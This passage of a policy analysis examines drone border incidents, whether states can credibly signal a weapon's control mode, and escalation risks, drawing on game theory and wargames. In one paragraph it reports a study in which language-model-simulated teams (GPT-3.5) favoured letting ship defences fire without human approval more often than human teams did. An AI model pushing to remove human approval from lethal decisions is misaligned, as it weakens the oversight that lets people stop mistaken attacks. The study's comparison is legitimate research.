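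Russia's foreign intelligence service responded to the same flights by claiming in May, without evidence, that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from the Baltic states, and it threatened Latvia with "just retribution". Latvia's president called the claim a lie. Ukraine's explanation had therefore persuaded the governments whose airspace its drones crossed, but Russia either disbelieved it or found it useful to ignore it. As of early December 2026, Russia had not carried out the threat.

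### Denials during the war with Iran

On 5 March 2026, drones hit the airport in Nakhchivan, a part of Azerbaijan that borders Iran, and landed near a school. *Aliyev Calls Iran Drone Strike In Azerbaijan's Nakhchivan Region 'Act Of Terror'* reports that two people were injured and that President Ilham Aliyev demanded an apology. Iran denied launching the drones and announced an investigation. Azerbaijan's defence ministry replied that it had tracked four drones from Iran through technical monitoring, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Iran’s Drone Attacks Strain Tensions between Baku and Tehran*.

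Azerbaijani prosecutors went further and said the drones had "remotely controlled explosive warheads" (Azerbaijan's Prosecutor General's Office, *Criminal case was launched over drone attack on civilian infrastructure in Nakhchivan* (2026)). They did not explain in the statement how they knew this. If someone in Iran was controlling the drones until the end of their flight, a navigation error would be a poor excuse. Three days after the attack, Azerbaijan's presidency said that the two presidents had spoken by telephone and that Iran's had again denied involvement (Daily Sabah, *Iran denies role in drone attack on Azerbaijan’s Nakhchivan* (2026)).

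Iran offered a different excuse for attacks on Oman, which had mediated its nuclear talks. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that what happened there "was not our choice" and that military units were isolated and following general instructions given in advance, according to Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026). A commander could describe a disconnected drone in almost the same words, though Araghchi was talking about people. ANA's *Iran Says It Will Decide When and How War Ends, Araghchi Asserts* (2026) reported that at about the same time he wrote that Iran's decentralised defence let it keep "full control" over how the war would end.

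The Middle East Forum, an American think tank critical of Iran, doubts in *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) that units acted independently, because Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones towards the United Arab Emirates on the first day. A salvo that large is good evidence of planning, but it does not disprove Araghchi's account of Oman, because isolated units could still have chosen targets after a planned opening attack. In either case, Iran had written the units' instructions and was responsible for them.

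### The incidents compared

| Incident | Link or navigation disrupted? | Public statement on who or what was in control | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Reaper, Afghanistan, 2009 | Yes, satellite link | US: it had lost control | US jet fired on it | Crashed before the border |
| US RQ-170, Iran, 2011 | Yes, cause disputed | US: operators lost control; Iran: it took over | Iran kept and displayed it | Iran refused to return it |
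| US glider, South China Sea, 2016 | No sign of it | None on control mode | US protested | China returned it in five days |
| Indian drone, Chinese border, 2017 | Yes, according to India | India: technical failure, control lost | China protested | Diplomatic settlement |
| Iranian drone, Israel, 2018 | None reported | Israel blamed Iranian operators | Israel struck sites in Syria | Israel lost an F-16 and widened its strikes |
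| US Global Hawk, Iran, 2019 | None reported | None about the drone; Trump suggested an Iranian officer's mistake | US prepared airstrikes | Strikes called off; cyberattack and sanctions |
| Drones from China, Kinmen, 2022 | None reported | None on control mode | Taiwan shot one down | No wider clash |
| US Reaper, Black Sea, 2023 | Video cut out at the collision | Russia: "uncontrolled flight" | US released video | Ministers spoke; flights continued |
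| Russian drones, Poland, 2025 | Belarus said so; Poland rejected an accident | Belarus: jamming sent drones off course | NATO shot down a few | Allied consultations, stronger air defence |
| Iranian Shahed, US carrier, February 2026 | Possibly | Iranian agency: contact lost | US jet shot it down | No immediate retaliation reported |
| Drones, Nakhchivan, March 2026 | None reported | Azerbaijan: remotely controlled warheads; Iran denied launching them | Azerbaijan demanded an apology | Presidents spoke; Iran still denied it |
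| Ukrainian strays, Baltic states and Finland, 2026 | Probably, in many cases | Ukraine: jamming, or Russian redirection | Alerts, shoot-downs, investigations | Apologies; Russian threats; strays continued |
| US Triton, Persian Gulf, April 2026 | Possibly | Reported lost-link code; no official explanation | None known | Crashed, cause unknown |
| US MQ-1, near Iran, May 2026 | None reported | None on control mode | US struck Iranian sites | Talks continued |

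No government in these cases publicly announced, before or during the encounter, which control mode its system was in. None said that a particular drone could not fire without a person's approval, or what it would do if it lost contact. The Triton's reported transponder code came closest to such an announcement, but it was a standard emergency code rather than a statement to Iran. India and Belarus did warn their neighbours quickly, India about its own drone and Belarus about drones it did not identify.

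Governments talked about control mainly when it helped them assign blame. After a drone crosses a border, its owner has a reason to say that nobody was steering it, and the country it entered has a reason to say that somebody was. Before an incident, the owner can reassure a rival by saying that a person is in control, but others could later hold that assurance against the owner.

A state may also stay silent for less calculating reasons. It was well known that a crew flew the Reapers by remote control, so there was little to announce. A state that admits it lost a link also tells an enemy that its jamming works. In several cases the owner may not have known what had happened, as Ukraine's use of "most likely" and "may have" suggests.

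### Private messages and missing cases

Governments may have told each other more in private, so the absence of public signals is only weak evidence about what rivals tell each other in a crisis. In June 2019, Iranian officials told Reuters that Trump had sent Tehran a warning through Oman, but Iran then publicly denied receiving it. The American and Russian defence ministers released only short summaries of their 2023 conversation about the Reaper. Ukraine has said it shares information about strays with Finland and Lithuania, and this might include the strays' programmed routes.

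People remotely piloted most of these systems or had programmed their routes beforehand. There is no good evidence that any of them was choosing its own targets at the time. A preprogrammed drone that drifts into Finland is dangerous where it comes down, but it does not search for targets. Finland might have reacted very differently to a drone that did, and jamming would have been a less reassuring explanation because the drone could still have attacked.

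The selection of cases probably makes escalation look rarer than it is. Two governments that settle an incident by telephone are free to describe it afterward, but if an incident leads to heavy fighting, accounts of the fighting soon focus on larger causes. Few people outside the two militaries are likely to learn much, for example, about each Reaper that Iran claims to have shot down in 2026.

Many harmless strays also go unnoticed, and their omission biases the selection the opposite way. Herem said Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, so 39 may be an undercount. In August, Estonians found the wreckage of a drone near the village of Aakre, and the authorities still do not know when it entered the country.

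## Could a signal of the autonomy level be believed?

None of those governments publicly announced a drone's control mode before an encounter, and a rival might not have believed them if they had. A navy might want to announce that a person controls its drone boat, to reassure a rival that someone will think before the boat fires and can stop it if something goes wrong. In a crisis, the same navy might prefer to announce that the boat will fire without human approval, to deter a rival who is counting on a nervous officer to hold back.

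Either announcement could be a lie. A navy whose boats choose their own targets would usually like its neighbours to think that an officer approves every shot, while one whose officers would probably hesitate to fire would like an enemy to think that they play no part in the decision.

### How much an announcement is worth

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. A costly signal would be expensive or difficult to send if it were false.

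Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a person controls an approaching drone. Suppose also that owners of human-controlled drones announce that a person is in control 95 percent of the time, and owners of autonomous drones make the same announcement 90 percent of the time because it is easy and might stop someone from shooting. Out of 200 drones, half of each kind, the observer would hear 95 true announcements and 90 false ones. An announcement would be true in 95 of 185 cases, so hearing one should raise the observer's belief from 50 percent to only about 51 percent.

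If the announcement is hard to fake, so that only 20 percent of autonomous drones can make it, the observer hears 95 true announcements and 20 false ones. The observer's belief that an announcement is true then rises to 83 percent. The wording is the same in both cases, and belief rises only because fewer of the announcements are false.

When the signal is more reliable, a drone that sends none is also less likely to be under human control. The probability is 33 percent in the first case and about 6 percent in the second. A more reliable signal therefore increases the risk that a human-controlled drone with a broken transmitter will be mistaken for an autonomous one.

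The signal's effect also depends on what the observer already believes. A hostile navy that gives the drone only a 10 percent chance of being under human control would raise that estimate to about 35 percent after receiving the harder-to-fake signal. The signal is therefore least likely to convince the governments that most need reassurance. The rate of faking may also rise above 20 percent, because lying becomes more useful once observers start to believe the signal.

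A state's declaration can be believable even without verification if lying would also hurt that state. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre compare a government that declares rules for its autonomous systems to a driver who announces that he will keep to the right. Other drivers can believe him because he would crash too if he were lying. Much the same reasoning applies to two captains trying to avoid a collision, but not when one is trying to work out whether the other's boat might shoot, because the other captain may then gain by lying.

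*Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites a game theory result that cheap talk about several issues can be informative where cheap talk about a single issue would not be, so even rivals can sometimes learn from it. Suppose a navy says that officers approve every shot from its boats at the northern end of a strait, but not at the southern end. This makes the northern boats look safer but the southern ones more dangerous. If the navy wants both to look safe, it gains little by naming the wrong end, so a rival has some reason to believe the statement. The argument weakens if the navy cares much more about one end than the other.

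### What a rival can and cannot check

States can easily lie about a system's control mode because it depends mostly on software. In CNAS's 2024 report, Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, concludes that autonomous weapons are likely to be "essentially indistinguishable" from remotely piloted ones.

CNAS's 2021 paper gives the example of a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show another pilot the missiles underneath. Sending that signal requires missiles, or at least good imitations. A false signal about autonomy is easier to send because a navy needs only a lamp and a switch.

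Shugart lists what a rival could verify about an uncrewed system. The rival may be able to see whether the system is armed, and with what. The rival can also track the system's position, speed and altitude, watch how it behaves in routine encounters, and look at its markings and lights. If the system broadcasts information about itself, the rival can compare the broadcast with data from radar and other sensors.

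Shugart's second list contains things that a rival could not readily verify. It includes whether a system is operating by remote control or autonomously, the rules it would follow if attacked or approached too closely, and how its government would react to losing it. A rival may not even know who owns the system, since governments sell the same models to several countries. Contractors also operate some craft for navies, such as the Saildrone boats that have worked for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf.

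Shugart lists lights and broadcasts among the verifiable items, which could make an autonomy light seem more trustworthy than it would be. A captain can verify that a boat is showing a light, but not that the light matches the software's actual autonomy level. If two navies agreed to use such lights, each could catch the other's boats showing no light, but would find it very hard to catch one showing the wrong light.

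The captain can learn a little more by watching the boat for longer. If it swerves a tenth of a second after another ship turns, software is almost certainly steering, because a person watching over a satellite link could not react so fast. A slow reaction is much weaker evidence that a person is steering, because a programmer can add a delay. Either way, the captain learns only about the steering. A boat can steer itself while an officer approves every shot, or be steered by an officer while its gun fires automatically.

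### Making reassurance expensive

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they ensure that they will suffer later if they fail to follow through, such as by making a public promise that voters would be angry to see broken. They sink costs when they spend money at the start, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

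*Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) complicates this result. Mobilisation does both things at once, because the government has to pay for it whatever happens and the extra forces improve its chances of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible in Slantchev's model, so a rival should treat an expensive deployment as evidence of resolve but not as proof.

Both models concern a government's willingness to fight, and spending does not reveal a control mode in the same way. A navy could build a large control room, fill it with operators and show it to journalists, and still let software fire the guns. The spending is evidence of human control only if it is a greater burden for a navy that is lying than for one that is telling the truth.

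A government could commit itself by promising publicly that an officer approves every shot from its boats and that it will accept responsibility for all of them. If a boat then fired on a fishing vessel, the government would find it much harder to blame a malfunction. A government whose boats choose their own targets should be more reluctant to make this promise, because it would be accepting responsibility for shots that no officer had considered.

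A government that lies in making the promise faces consequences only if someone discovers the truth, and the records that would reveal it are on the government's own computers. An honest government also takes a risk, because a boat that should wait for approval might fire because of a fault. Some honest governments would presumably stay silent for that reason, which makes the signal less informative.

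Sinking costs can be more convincing if the navy gives up something it would need to carry out the lie. For example, it could use visibly unarmed boats for patrols near a rival's coast and keep its armed boats elsewhere. CNAS's 2021 paper similarly suggests that governments could associate particular types of craft with particular behaviour, much as some aircraft can carry nuclear weapons and others cannot.

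This is expensive and makes the navy less flexible, since it needs separate fleets and cannot arm a patrol boat at short notice. But a rival can see whether a boat has a gun, while it cannot check the boat's code by looking. The method works badly for boats that ram their targets with explosives inside the hull, because they may look unarmed until impact.

### The threat to fire automatically

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea behind automatic threats to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to explain how governments could make a commitment more believable by tying their own hands. A leader can still break a public promise and accept the embarrassment, whereas an autonomous weapon could leave nobody able to break it.

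Steven Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, applies this to a naval blockade. The defender sets its uncrewed vessels to attack any foreign craft that comes within a certain distance, and tries to tell the approaching fleet that it has done so. What happens depends on whether the weapons work predictably and whether the approaching fleet gets the message. Sacks, a captain in the US Marine Corps Reserve, names the four combinations:

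| | The defender gets its warning across | The defender does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The weapons work predictably** | Tripwire Deterrence | Single-Side Uncertainty |
| **They do not** | Tripwire Bluff | Brinkmanship Deterrence |

Sacks considers Tripwire Deterrence the most stable, because both sides know where the line is and what will happen if someone crosses it. A Tripwire Bluff holds only until the other side begins to doubt the weapons, which gives it a reason to test them. In Single-Side Uncertainty, the approaching commander has to decide whether to cross without knowing that the weapons would work.

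Sacks therefore recommends testing such weapons openly, even though rivals would learn something about how they perform. Open tests would help show that a blockade could work. But they show only what the weapons can do in autonomous mode, not that the mode is on today or that the navy has no way to turn it off. The navy would find it as hard to prove that no override exists as to prove that one does. If the approaching commander suspects that an admiral is watching and could turn the mode off, the commander must again guess whether the admiral has the nerve to let the weapons attack.

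A modest threat is easier to believe. CNAS's 2021 paper gives the example of a government declaring that its autonomous ship will fire back if anyone fires at it. The declaration is plausible because most governments would want their ships to do that anyway. If every country adopted the rule, and no autonomous ship ever fired first, the result could be stable. A government could also claim to have built a machine that would start a war in response to some act and that no leader could stop. Horowitz and Scharre do not think anyone would believe this claim, because leaders have too strong a reason to keep the ability to stop such a machine.

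Drones are also a poor way to show commitment. Sacks cites the brigade that the United States sent to West Berlin in 1961 to deter a Soviet invasion. An attack on the city would have meant attacking American soldiers, which would have made it hard for Washington to stay out. Sinking ten uncrewed boats kills no one, so their owner can more easily decide not to respond. President Trump made a similar point in 2019 after Iran shot down a Global Hawk drone, when he said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard.

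A public test in which a navy's boats choose and hit their own targets supports a threat to use them that way, but it also gives a rival less reason to believe in peacetime that those boats cannot fire without an officer's approval. A navy that wants to convey both the threat and the reassurance may have to use different boats for each.

### Codes, lights and broadcasts

Pilots and sailors already use standard signals to tell strangers that something is wrong. Nobody designed these signals to show who controls a weapon, but crews know many of them, which would be an advantage over a new system.

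An aircraft's transponder answers air-traffic radar with a four-digit code. When an uncrewed aircraft loses its control link, the operator can no longer send instructions, so onboard software has to select 7400, the lost-link code that the American Triton reportedly sent. A controller cannot tell from this code whether the aircraft is armed or whether its software may release a weapon. The code also does not apply to an aircraft that is choosing its own targets while its link is working. Military crews can also switch a transponder off.

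A vessel is "not under command" if an exceptional circumstance prevents it from manoeuvring as the collision rules require. Other ships generally have to keep out of its way, and at night it shows two red lights, one above the other. A drone boat with a jammed rudder would qualify, whether or not a person was supervising it, but one that had lost its link and could still steer around other ships would not. If it showed the red lights anyway, other crews would wrongly conclude that it could not avoid their ships.

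Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, argues that the collision rules need updating for uncrewed vessels, including the rules on lights, shapes and sounds. He also wants a way to signal that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue", meaning that its owner no longer has effective control. A separate light for this would avoid confusion with a jammed rudder, but it would give little warning. The rules require a small boat's all-round lights to be visible from two nautical miles, which a boat at 30 knots covers in four minutes.

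Ships can signal farther with AIS, the Automatic Identification System, which broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio. The broadcast also includes a navigational status, such as "at anchor" or "not under command". Governments could agree to add a status for a vessel that has lost its link, or one whose weapons need a person's approval. However, a crew normally sets the status by hand and can forget to change it. Warships are also exempt from the requirement to carry AIS.

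### The new code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary for now. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The MASS Code excludes warships and naval auxiliaries, so it would not apply to an armed drone boat even if it were binding.

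It is still a useful model because the drafters had to deal with control modes in some detail. A ship's documents should describe each mode, including which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, who or what supervises them, and where the supervisors are. The mode may change during a voyage. If the ship can no longer operate within its limits, it should enter a "fallback state", a safe condition its designers chose in advance, and notify its crew and remote operators.

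All this information goes to the ship's own people and the authorities that approve it. The main chapters of the code do not require a ship to show its control mode to other ships. An autonomous cargo ship has to follow the collision rules, so it would show two red lights if it could not manoeuvre, but a nearby captain would have no standard way to tell whether a person or a computer was steering. This may be reasonable for cargo ships, since another captain mainly needs to know whether the ship will follow the rules, but a captain near an armed vessel also needs to know whether it will shoot.

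The word "autonomous" could also mislead a captain who did see it on a label. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, points out that the draft text defined autonomy as operation without human intervention, yet required human oversight. The adopted version keeps both elements, so a ship could be autonomous under the code and still have a human master who can intervene.

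A binding version is planned to enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

### What a navy would give away

A navy has good reasons not to label its boats, even truthfully. The simplest is that a broadcast reveals where the boat is. A small boat that sits low in the water can be hard to find on radar, which may be its best protection. A boat could also hardly monitor a rival's fleet while broadcasting its own position every few seconds.

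The navy could reduce this problem by having the boat signal only when another vessel comes close, or only in reply to a query. The navy loses very little by signalling to a crew that can already see the boat. But the other crew then learns the control mode late, perhaps only minutes before it has to decide what to do.

An enemy's jamming crew that detected a lost-link signal would also know at once that it had found the right frequency and enough power. Likewise, if a state announces that a person must approve every shot, an enemy learns that it might be able to stop the boat from firing by jamming its link.

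The best reply is to limit such signals to peacetime, when a navy loses little if a boat cannot shoot for an hour. But if 50 boats stopped signalling on the same evening during a crisis, a rival might conclude that the navy was about to attack, even if it was only worried about jamming.

Labels could encourage harassment too. In CNAS's 2024 report, Shugart warns that a rival might provoke an uncrewed system to study its reaction, which could reveal an autonomous system's programming or the training and doctrine of a remotely piloted system's operators. With a label, the rival would know which of these it was observing. A bold captain might also infer from the label that the boat had no crew to hurt and would not shoot without permission from someone far away. But rivals can provoke unlabelled boats as well, and a believable warning that the boat will fire back would make provoking it riskier.

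### False, outdated and misunderstood signals

Someone other than the owner could also send the signal. AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them, so a third party wanting to start a fight could broadcast that a navy's boat had switched to automatic fire. IMO has approved an alternative, the VHF data exchange system (VDES), which adds authentication to make impersonation harder. IMO expects the rules for it to enter into force on 1 January 2028.

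Authentication would help to show that the message came from the navy in question, but not that its content was true. In the numerical example, authentication would remove forgeries by outsiders, but the owner of an autonomous drone could still announce that a person was in control.

A true signal can also become false within seconds, for example if a crew switches a gun like the Phalanx to automatic or a boat changes mode because it has lost its link. A painted marking cannot change that quickly, but a light or broadcast could if the weapon's software updated it whenever the mode changed. Operators would then be less likely to leave the wrong signal on by mistake, although the rival would still have to trust that the navy had connected the signal to the software honestly.

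People may misunderstand even an honest, up-to-date signal. According to CNAS's 2021 paper, operators have sometimes caused accidents by misunderstanding their own automated systems, and an outside observer would find such systems much harder to understand. The paper warns that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal. A light that meant "autonomous" would be a poor choice, because one captain might take it to mean automatic steering and another automatic fire. A signal that meant "no shot without an officer's approval" would be much clearer, though harder to verify.

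A signal about what a drone will do is easier to check than one about who controls it, because outsiders can observe a system's behaviour but not its code, as CNAS's 2021 paper notes. Suppose a government tells its neighbours that any of its drones sending code 7400 will keep its weapons off, climb to a set height and fly a published route home. The neighbours cannot check from a distance whether the weapons are off, but they can track the drone's height and route on radar.

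This would also make the code less attractive as an excuse. A government that wanted to pass off a spying mission as a lost link would have to send its drone home along the published route, which would end the mission. If the drone sent the code and then circled a naval base for an hour, few people would believe it was following its lost-link instructions. However, a drone that has lost both its link and satellite navigation may stray from the route without anyone having lied, and heavy jamming often causes both failures.

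## Do autonomy and lost links make escalation more likely?

A government could misjudge who controls a rival's drone without going to war over it. CNAS notes that few major wars have begun with a close encounter between ships or aircraft. Many analysts fear that autonomous weapons and lost communication links could change that. Much of their writing relies on imagined crises, such as the five scenarios in Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*. Scenarios can show how escalation might happen but not how often people would act that way, so several researchers have used wargames and surveys to see what officers, officials and ordinary citizens would do.

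### How a crisis could get worse

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists a "flash war" among the risks in its summary of the debate. Suppose two navies' drone boats meet in a strait and one mistakes a sharp turn for an attack. It fires, the other side's boats return fire, and more boats join in. If each exchange takes five seconds and an admiral needs five minutes to reach a minister, the boats can go through 60 exchanges before the two speak.

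Speed also affects the minister, because people under time pressure rely more on quick, intuitive judgement than on careful reasoning, as Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). But a flash war can happen only if both navies have let their boats fire without approval. If one navy's boats wait for a person's approval, the exchange slows to human speed after the first shots.

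A state hit by a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could also believe the attack was ordered, because it would see the missile but not the software fault that launched it. In 1964 bad weather and false radar returns led American forces to believe that North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked them in the Gulf of Tonkin. CNAS says the attack was apparently "completely imaginary", but the United States responded by entering the war directly. If an autonomous weapon malfunctioned, the victim would be responding to a real attack, although nobody had intended it.

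The Tonkin case also shows that a mistake seldom causes escalation by itself. According to CNAS, the American defence secretary appears to have lied to Congress because he wanted deeper involvement in Vietnam. A malfunction can likewise serve as a justification for a government that already wants to fight, though a government that wants to avoid fighting has more reason to find out what happened.

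Jamming could look like the start of an attack. CNAS expects American and Chinese forces to try to paralyse each other's command networks early in a war, so a commander who loses contact with all their drones has reason for alarm. There is less reason where jamming is common. Suppose a commander believes that an attack tonight is 5 percent likely, that an attacker would jam first 90 percent of the time, and that jamming occurs on 10 percent of nights without an attack. Once jamming starts, the estimated chance of an attack rises to 32 percent. If jamming occurs on half of the nights without an attack, as it might near a war zone, the estimate rises to only about 9 percent.

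The same reasoning applies to faults that resemble jamming. In 2025, a Starlink outage left US Navy drone boats adrift off California. This was only a nuisance, but if it had happened during a standoff near Taiwan, an officer might have mistaken it for the first attack of a war.

A commander who expects to lose the link may act before it fails. With an hour of contact left, the commander can order a strike while people can still aim it, authorise the drones to choose targets later, or accept that the drones may achieve nothing. An early strike starts the fighting, and letting the drones choose targets removes the person who could stop it. The temptation to strike is greatest at sea, where CNAS argues that the side that attacks effectively first usually wins. A surprise missile attack could leave a smaller navy larger than its opponent within minutes.

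Autonomy might weaken the temptation to strike before jamming starts. A commander has to use a drone early if it needs its operator until impact, but loses less by waiting if it can finish an approved strike without a link. Critics worry about software that can do this because nobody can stop it, but it might also give a nervous commander a reason to hold back.

Horowitz discusses a similar problem in nuclear command, where leaders who fear being defeated very quickly might delegate launch authority in advance. He also gives reasons to expect caution. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and armed forces want weapons that work. These reasons apply to drones too, though less strongly, because a mistake with one drone would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch.

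Finally, a weapon that is out of contact may keep attacking after a ceasefire because no one can call it off. Suppose a ceasefire begins at noon and a munition launched at 11:30 can search for two hours. It could destroy a vehicle at 13:15, and the other side would see the strike as a violation. Armies had a similar problem before radio, when British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe. If a munition's battery lasts only two hours, commanders can stop launches two hours before the ceasefire. Planning is harder for an underwater drone that can wait for weeks.

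### Why losing a machine might calm a crisis

The main counterargument is that people retaliate less for the loss of a machine than for the loss of a person. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) calls this "remote-controlled restraint" and gives two reasons. First, a government that has lost little has less need to destroy the weapon that did the damage or to prove its resolve. Second, a wrecked drone provokes less anger than a dead crew, and angry people take more risks.

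He contrasts two incidents on the Turkish border in 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is suggestive, but a jet is also worth more than a small drone, and Russia may have been angrier about the jet because Turkey had already shot down the drone.

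Shugart compares the loss of uncrewed systems to a pressure-release valve. Two governments can harass and even destroy each other's drones without either having to explain a death to its public. A navy can sink a drone boat when it wants a response stronger than a protest but less severe than sinking a crewed ship.

A drone also has no pilot to capture. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, a summit between the two countries collapsed. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone, because the Soviet Union would have been embarrassed to admit the intrusion and the United States would have ignored the loss in public.

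A malfunction, or a claim of one, can help both governments avoid escalation. The owner can apologise without admitting that it ordered the action, and the victim can accept the apology without looking weak. President Trump offered Iran a similar excuse in 2019 when he suggested that an Iranian officer had shot down an American drone by mistake. However, an excuse only helps if the victim wants one. Poland did not, and rejected the suggestion that Russian drones had strayed into its airspace by accident.

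Restraint after each incident may also lead to more incidents. Lin-Greenberg warns in his 2025 book, which Schleusener quotes, that lower risks create "a moral hazard", because leaders with drones will launch operations they would not have launched with pilots. Rivals, in turn, shoot at drones more readily. MIT News points out that NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones in their airspace, but they intercepted, and did not shoot down, the three Russian fighters that entered Estonia in September 2025. A further wargame by Lin-Greenberg also suggests that leaders are more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft.

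The overall risk therefore depends on both the number of incidents and the chance that each one escalates. Suppose two rivals shoot down five of each other's crewed aircraft in a decade, and each incident has a 10 percent chance of leading to serious fighting. That gives an average of 0.5 serious clashes per decade. If they switch to drones, the chance might fall to 2 percent per incident, but with 30 incidents the average would rise slightly, to 0.6. The experiments give some evidence about the chance per incident but much less about the number of incidents.

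### Four Predators and three crewed planes

Lin-Greenberg ran the clearest experiment on this question. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as an American planning staff and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis between two invented countries. Katunia, a hostile state, had fired a missile at an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia.

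He used what War on the Rocks describes as control and treatment games, which run in parallel and differ in one respect. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was an MC-12 whose four crew members had all died.

None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, and all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred measures such as a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for later flights, or a show of force near the border. One threatened to strike if Katunia did it again. Among the crewed teams, two proposed strikes on Katunian military sites, and the third planned to attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

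Seven teams is a very small sample, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If three teams would have recommended strikes regardless of what they had lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times.

The players' discussions help explain the result. Players joked about the drone, and one suggested sending Katunia the bill. One team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." In a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Even so, both groups argued mostly about deterrence and reputation, not revenge. The drone teams worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks. The crewed teams tried to keep their strikes limited, and one chose to target a single missile launcher instead of the whole air-defence network.

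In the wargame, the loss of a crewed aircraft always killed four people, so the players might have been reacting to the deaths rather than the type of aircraft. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 American military officers. He told them that a rival had shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose stronger responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot had been rescued.

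The choice of drone probably also encouraged restraint. A Predator cost about $4 million, compared with $17 million for an MC-12, and one player said Katunia was "helping us out" by getting rid of old drones. A navy might worry much more about losing a rare surveillance drone that it depends on for early warning. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, especially from states with few drones.

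More importantly, every drone in the game was remotely piloted, had a working link as far as the players knew, and was the target of an attack. The experiment is good evidence of how American officers respond when a rival destroys their drone, but not of how they would respond if a rival's autonomous drone killed Americans.

### Deciding whether to let the machine fire

A wargame described in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) came closer to that problem. Its 107 players had academic, government, military or intelligence backgrounds and were divided into 21 teams. They played senior American officials advising the president during a crisis near Taiwan in 2026. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group and had fired light weapons at a helicopter, and American crews were struggling to keep up.

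The carrier group had a new AI system that linked the ships' defences. It could choose targets and either fire by itself or leave the firing to a person. According to the briefing, full autonomy would make the defences 25 to 30 percent more effective because they would fire faster. Players had to recommend a control mode and rules on when ships could shoot. They could also leave both targeting and firing to people, or order the ships to hold fire.

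Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the system had assessed threats correctly in 70 to 85 percent of tests, and told others that it had done so in 95 to 99 percent. They also told some teams that the crews had only basic training, and others that the crews had trained extensively in similar conditions.

Neither fact had a statistically significant effect on what the teams recommended, although accuracy seemed to make some difference. That is surprising, because the two versions of the system differed greatly in accuracy. The scenario included hundreds of incidents over three days. If the system had assessed 300 boats or aircraft, the less accurate version would have got 45 to 90 wrong, and the more accurate one 3 to 15. But with only 21 teams, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, so it does not show that officials don't care whether such a system works.

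The paper mainly compares people with language models playing the same game. The human teams were less inclined to let the defences fire by themselves than teams simulated by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The paper gives less detail about how the human teams divided among the control modes.

In the second half of the game, every team learned that the system had not performed as intended, regardless of what the team had recommended earlier. An American destroyer in the system had fired on militia boats and caused many Chinese casualties. Some teams then saw China call for calm and withdraw its boats, while others saw it claim the seas around Taiwan and move to control the airspace. The two groups' responses differed significantly.

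The game included a fatal malfunction, but it tested only the owner's reaction. The organisers wrote China's response in advance, so nobody played a Chinese leader deciding whether to believe that software had killed the militia crews. The game also had no matching set of teams facing the same deaths after a human officer had given the order, so it could not show whether autonomy made a difference.

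### Crises with many machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 study by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. This supports the flash-war argument, but only as a possibility, because the game does not show that people would have handled the same crisis better. To test that, researchers would need a matching game in which people made the decisions.

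The players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve, much as governments do by moving troops. In a real crisis the other side would have trouble verifying such a change, so the warning might go unnoticed or look like preparation for an attack.

RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment. These findings seem to conflict, but both could be right if an ally cares mostly that American forces are present, while an enemy cares whether attacking them would kill Americans.

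According to RAND, machines will probably also be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. If a frigate turned away and switched off its targeting radar, an opposing captain might see that it was trying to avoid a fight. Software that tracked only range and speed would register the greater distance but might keep treating the frigate as a target.

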